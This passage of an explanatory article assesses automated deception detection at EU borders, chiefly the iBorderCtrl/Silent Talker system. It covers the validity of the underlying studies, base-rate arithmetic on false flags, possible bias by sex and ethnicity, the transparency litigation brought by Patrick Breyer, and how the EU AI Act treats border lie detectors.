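In a study that first appeared in 2024, Suen and colleagues made a much stronger claim for automated detection. They claimed that AI can recognise lying by job applicants from the face and head far better than human interviewers can. They recorded 121 people in real video interviews for a company in Taiwan. The applicants then filled in a confidential questionnaire about how far they had honestly promoted themselves, invented or embellished things, and covered up weaknesses. The researchers trained neural networks to predict these scores from the video. The predictions correlated with the applicants' own answers at 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect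 correlation.

Those correlations have the same flaw as Silent Talker's 96%. The researchers cut each interview into 11 five-minute clips, each starting a minute after the last, so neighbouring clips shared four minutes of footage. They divided the 1,331 clips at random, 80% for training and the rest for validation and testing, and do not mention keeping each person's clips together. If they did not, a test clip would on average have had eight other clips of the same person in the training data, all with the same questionnaire scores, so a network could do very well by recognising the applicant.

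Suen and colleagues also tried the networks on 30 new applicants. The correlations dropped to between 0.53 and 0.72, so the share of the variation that the networks explained (the square of the correlation) fell from 79–92% to about 28–52%. With only 30 people, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.75, though all of it is above zero. The human interviewers' correlations were between -0.26 and 0.15.

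This is better evidence than a role-play in one respect, since the applicants wanted the job and chose what to say. But the networks predicted how much deception a person admitted to over a whole interview, and did not pick out particular lies. Their predictions may have reflected personality. Suen and colleagues found that applicants whom another program rated, from their faces, as more neurotic and less extraverted reported making more things up. A shy, anxious manner could therefore raise an honest applicant's predicted score.

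The comparison with people is also uneven, because the networks learned from 121 examples with the correct questionnaire scores, while the interviewers apparently had none and hardly agreed with one another. The 30 new applicants came from the same company's interviews, so the study didn't test the networks in a new setting. It supports a modest link between facial behaviour and self-reported exaggeration in one kind of interview, but it doesn't show that software can detect lies at a border.

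The EU has paid for another border tool that analyses behaviour. Bonini (2026), in *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*, reports an MEP's complaint about a system that analyses blinking, hand movements, posture and laughter, from the Dutch research institute TNO and the company Vicarvision. The migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, answered that the Commission had not funded projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" for border checks. He said the research had improved understanding of the technology's limitations, but the answer Bonini quotes contains no accuracy figures.

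Vicarvision told Investico, a Dutch investigative journalism platform, that it had looked only at behavioural indicators that might help a border guard. Bruno Verschuere, a lie-detection researcher at the University of Amsterdam, disagreed, arguing that a test that uses a signal or measurement to distinguish truth from lies is a lie detector, whatever its makers call it. By that definition, Silent Talker is also a lie detector.

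### Two meanings of "pseudoscience"

Some critics who call iBorderCtrl pseudoscience mean that its premise is false, while others mean that nobody has tested the device well enough. Evidence against one criticism does not rebut the other.

The first charge is only partly right. Research on cues counts heavily against the idea that lying produces a reliable, universal sign in the face, but Silent Talker needs only the weaker premise that some combinations of movements are somewhat more common among liars. Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis makes that premise plausible but doesn't establish it for the face alone.

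Verschuere (2024), in *Lie Detection*, offers a useful standard for the second charge. He counts it as pseudoscience to claim an accuracy that the evidence does not support. His other warning signs include avoiding peer review and relabelling a lie test as something else when results disappoint. Errors alone do not make a test pseudoscientific, because every instrument makes them. Nor does Verschuere count using a test of unknown validity as pseudoscience, though it may waste money.

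By this standard the developers' 2018 paper does fairly well. They published even their worst results and said they needed more data. The company has been less open. When MIT Technology Review asked about its small samples, a spokesperson said its experiments covered "hundreds" of people in total, but that some of them were commercial and confidential, so other researchers can't check those. The European Commission went further, promoting the lie detector's "unique approach" as a success in October 2018, ten months before the project ended.

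## What the errors mean for travellers

In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept took the avatar interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly. ADDS classified four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100.

After the interview, the traveller gets a QR code to show at the border. A guard scans it with a handheld tablet, sees the score, takes fingerprints and compares the face recorded during the interview with the passport. The Hungarian officer who looked at the reporter's result said the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. Travellers do not usually see their results, and The Intercept got its reporter's only by filing a data access request under European privacy law. A traveller the guards turned away would rarely know whether the avatar interview had influenced the decision.

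The score of 48 is hard to interpret. The system judged 12 of the 16 answers truthful, which is 75%, so the score is not simply the share of answers that passed. According to The Intercept, the number of answers it judged false determines whether a traveller counts as medium or high risk.

### Four false answers out of sixteen

In the developers' own test on nine pairs of volunteers, the network was wrong about the truthful ones 24.45% of the time on average. If that rate applied to each of 16 answers, an honest traveller could expect about four to be judged false (16 × 0.2445 = 3.9).

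If the answers were also independent, an honest traveller would have only a 1% chance of getting through all 16 without a flag. But the traveller's face, lighting, webcam and habits stay the same throughout the interview, so a network that misjudges a person once will probably do so again. Some honest travellers would pass easily, while others would be flagged on most questions. The results published by O'Shea and colleagues also suggest this, as three of their nine truthful test volunteers got perfect scores. If the percentages refer to individual answers, independent errors at that rate would produce a perfect run of 13 less than 3% of the time.

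The reporter's 16 answers are therefore closer to one observation than to 16. Her case shows that an honest person can get a bad result from the border version, but it neither confirms the developers' error rate nor shows that the system is worse than they claimed. Even if her answers were independent, four errors in 16 answers would be compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 52%. Her case also provides no evidence about how many liars the system catches.

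### How many flagged travellers would be lying

For a border force, the useful number is the share of flagged travellers who are really lying. It depends on the base rate, meaning the share of liars among everyone screened. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated it with Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, s the share of liars the system flags and f the share of honest people it flags, then

share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

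They took s = 0.7366 and f = 0.2445 from the 2018 test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 travellers are lying. The system flags about 37 of them and misses 13. (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik's text has 38 caught, but their own table gives 36.8.) It also flags 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so only about 14% of the flags are right. The rarer liars are, the worse this gets:

| Liars among travellers | Liars flagged per 1,000 travellers | Honest people flagged per 1,000 travellers | Flags that are right |
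|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 184 | 183 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 37 | 232 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 244 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 244 | 0.03% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to a real border. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found no estimate in the project's public documents. They conclude that the tool is very unlikely to work in practice. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council, which they cite, reached a similar conclusion about using the polygraph for mass screening, even if the polygraph worked as well as its vendors claimed.

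That conclusion is right if "work" means identifying liars, but a flag still multiplies the odds that someone is lying by s / f, or about three. With 50 liars in 1,000 travellers, guards would find 37 liars by searching the 269 who were flagged, and about 13 by searching 269 at random. But more than a quarter of all travellers would face extra checks, which works against the project's main objective. According to CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's official report, that objective was technology that could speed up border crossings.

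The calculation also has a weakness that Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik don't discuss. The 2018 percentages probably count answers, while the calculation treats them as verdicts on whole travellers. The nine pairs allow a rough correction:

- If the system flagged anyone with more than half of their answers judged false, it would have caught seven of the nine deceptive volunteers and flagged one of the nine truthful ones. With one liar in 20, about 27% of flags would be right.
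- The reporter got a recommendation for further checks with only a quarter of her answers judged false. Under a rule that strict, the system would have caught eight deceptive volunteers but flagged four truthful ones, and about 10% of flags would be right.

With so few volunteers these figures are very imprecise, but neither rule comes close to making most flags correct.

Developers can reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence before the system flags someone, but it will then miss more liars. Khan and colleagues tried this on one run of their random forest. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 19% of truthful slots and missed 30% of deceptive ones. With a cut-off of 0.95, it wrongly flagged only 3% but missed 48%. If the error rates at the higher cut-off held for whole travellers, and one in 20 were lying, nearly half of the flags would be right. However, in the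 same table, a cut-off of 0.05, which should flag almost every slot, supposedly clears 78% of truthful ones and reaches 89% accuracy, better than the random forest's best result in the ten main runs, so the whole table needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Does a human guard correct the errors?

The developers defend the system by saying that the guard makes the final decision and that immature tools had little weight in the risk score. Khan and colleagues write that such systems should operate only with a human in the loop.

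The reporter's case partly supports them, because the false positive had no consequences for her at the border. A suitcase search can also clear someone whom the system wrongly flags for smuggling. It is harder to clear a traveller whose answer about a relative or the purpose of a trip scored badly, because the guard sees the score but not the reasons for it.

Minkin and Brandner warn that guards could make wrong decisions because automated results seem authoritative. They argue that a support tool is justified only if it is more accurate than human experts. That is probably too strict, because a less accurate tool can still help if it makes different mistakes from the guard. But the developers' 2018 and 2021 papers tested classifiers alone and did not compare guards' decisions with and without the scores, so the effect of having a guard review the scores is an assumption. Any benefit could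 also wear off. With one liar in 1,000 travellers, a guard would check about 330 flagged people for each liar found, and might well stop taking the flags seriously.

The low weight given to immature tools is a better defence of the prototype than of lie detection. If the ADDS score hardly counted, it did little harm but also contributed little. The weight depended on a tool's readiness rather than its accuracy, so the influence of ADDS would have grown as it matured, even if its error rate had stayed the same.

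### What the network could learn from sex and ethnicity

Errors may also fall more heavily on some travellers than on others. The 32 volunteers in the 2018 experiment were unevenly divided:

| Group | Deceptive | Truthful | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Men | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Asian or Arabic | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| White European | 13 | 9 | 59% |

O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance might have influenced the network. In such a sample, women are more likely than men to be labelled "deceptive", and nothing in the training prevents the network from using that difference to separate the labels.

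The network received the clue directly if sex was one of its 38 inputs. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik state that it was, and a later study by Khan and colleagues indirectly supports this. They ranked their channels by importance, using a method that produces one component per input. They report 38 components, two more than the number of behavioural channels, so gender and ethnicity were apparently included in that analysis. The network probably received both attributes in 2018 too, but this is not certain.

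O'Shea and colleagues list the sex of each of their 18 test volunteers. Classifying every woman as deceptive and every man as truthful, regardless of behaviour, would have been right for 13 of them, or 72%, almost as good as the network's 75%.

The network's errors follow the same pattern. It was right about deceptive women 87% of the time on average and about deceptive men 57%. Among truthful volunteers, it averaged 80% for the men and scored 38% for the only truthful woman tested, the lowest score in the group. Sex cannot fully explain the results, since the network also did somewhat better than chance on the men alone. These averages are based on only a few people, some of whom may have appeared twice. Still, the system was trained on just three truthful women, so an honest woman at the border would have good reason to worry about it.

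Mambreyan and Punskaya's *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* examines the same shortcut in other data, a set of 121 courtroom clips on which lie-detection programs had reached accuracies as high as 99%. Women lie more often than men in these clips. To test how this imbalance affects lie detection, the researchers trained a program to recognise only a person's sex, then had it guess "lie" for every woman and "truth" for every man.

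White Europeans in the Manchester sample were more often in the deceptive group, which could bias the system against them. The test results do not show a clear effect, as truthful volunteers scored about 75% in both ethnic groups. But the system was meant for non-EU citizens, and more than two-thirds of the people it was trained on were white Europeans, so its error rate for everyone else is largely unknown.

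Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he was concerned that iBorderCtrl might discriminate by ethnic origin. He asked whether it evaluated only possible lies or also physical traits such as "the color of the skin, the cut of the eyes". Silent Talker has channels for blushing and half-closed eyes, which could plausibly work less well on some skin tones and eye shapes. The developers' papers give no error rates for individual channels by ethnic group.

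The project conceded on its website that the lie detector would affect travellers' fundamental rights. But it argued that because the test was voluntary, "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur". That doesn't follow, because a system can treat one volunteer worse than another. The argument also applies only to the pilot. O'Shea and colleagues wrote that in the final system, travellers who pre-registered would be "required" to take the interview, subject to informed consent. By 2021 the project had softened its position. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) quoted a statement on its website that new border technologies may carry human rights risks that need more research and mitigation "before a concept goes live".

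Three of the developers, Crockett, O’Shea and Khan, studied sex differences in *Automated Deception Detection of Males and Females From Non-Verbal Facial Micro-Gestures* (2020). They trained classifiers on men only, women only and both together. The cues differed between the sexes, and the mixed classifier was less accurate for both men and women than the one trained only on their own sex. Apart from the effect of each sex's share of the data, the researchers found "no striking disadvantageous effect".

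This is weak reassurance, because their dataset probably covers the same 32 people, including the same three truthful women. It has 86,584 slots, two fewer than the 2018 one. Khan and colleagues call the results inconclusive and say the study needs a larger sample. If the cues differ between men and women, removing sex from the inputs may not fix this, because a network could partly infer sex from the way people move. The 2021 dataset was large enough for a better test, with 40 women and 48 Asian or Arabic participants, but Khan and colleagues did not report error rates by group.

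### What the border trials left on record

The trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia could have replaced much of this guesswork with data. Answering for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Johansson (2020) said that detailed results were not yet available and that the project would publish research reports later that year. Four years later, Minkin and Brandner found no public results from the trials.

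There may be no error rate to publish. Patrick Breyer, then a German Pirate Party MEP, asked the Commission two parliamentary questions about the project. According to Breyer's own page, the commissioner had to admit that the project had not evaluated what share of participants the system classed as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for certain groups. Breyer opposes the project, and this is his paraphrase. If it is accurate, the trials tested whether the equipment ran at a border but not whether the lie detector worked there.

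Breyer also went to court for the project's documents. According to the EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2021), a report prepared for the hearing, the EU's research agency released some further documents to him in January 2019 but refused others. It withheld the ethics adviser's first report because that report assessed the project's tools and methods. The Intercept reports that the Hermes Center, a digital rights group in Milan, received hundreds of pages that same year, many of them completely blacked out.

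The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale* gave Breyer a partial victory on 15 December 2021. According to debandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the agency had not fully examined his request for documents on the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out. Breyer then received a large number of documents, many of them redacted. General discussion of the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology became public, but material on iBorderCtrl's own tools did not, including the project's discussion of false positives, discrimination and ways to reduce them.

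Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed the partners' commercial interests. The EU Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, holding that public funding can create a genuine public interest in access, but that this is not enough to override commercial confidentiality. As debandt notes, the judges did fault the lower court for presuming that researchers had respected fundamental rights because a rule obliged them to, but this error did not change the outcome. Breyer took some comfort from the ruling in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, reading it as limiting secrecy to the "tools and technologies" a project develops and as leaving room for access even while research is under way.

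Redacted passages of the project's communications plan came to light in 2021. Breyer reports that the partners acknowledged in the plan that using the lie detector at borders would need a new legal basis. They planned to approach MEPs, the Commission and border authorities to encourage legal reforms.

### Border lie detectors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but does not ban lie detectors at borders. Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" for migration, asylum and border control as high-risk, where other EU or national law permits them. The Act therefore regulates these tools but does not provide the legal basis that the iBorderCtrl partners thought they would need.

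Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, declare each system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it and are aware of the tendency to rely too much on its results. Where appropriate, the instructions for the border force must also cover how well the system performs on particular groups of people.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III uses, including border lie detectors, from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities will have to register the border systems they use, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.
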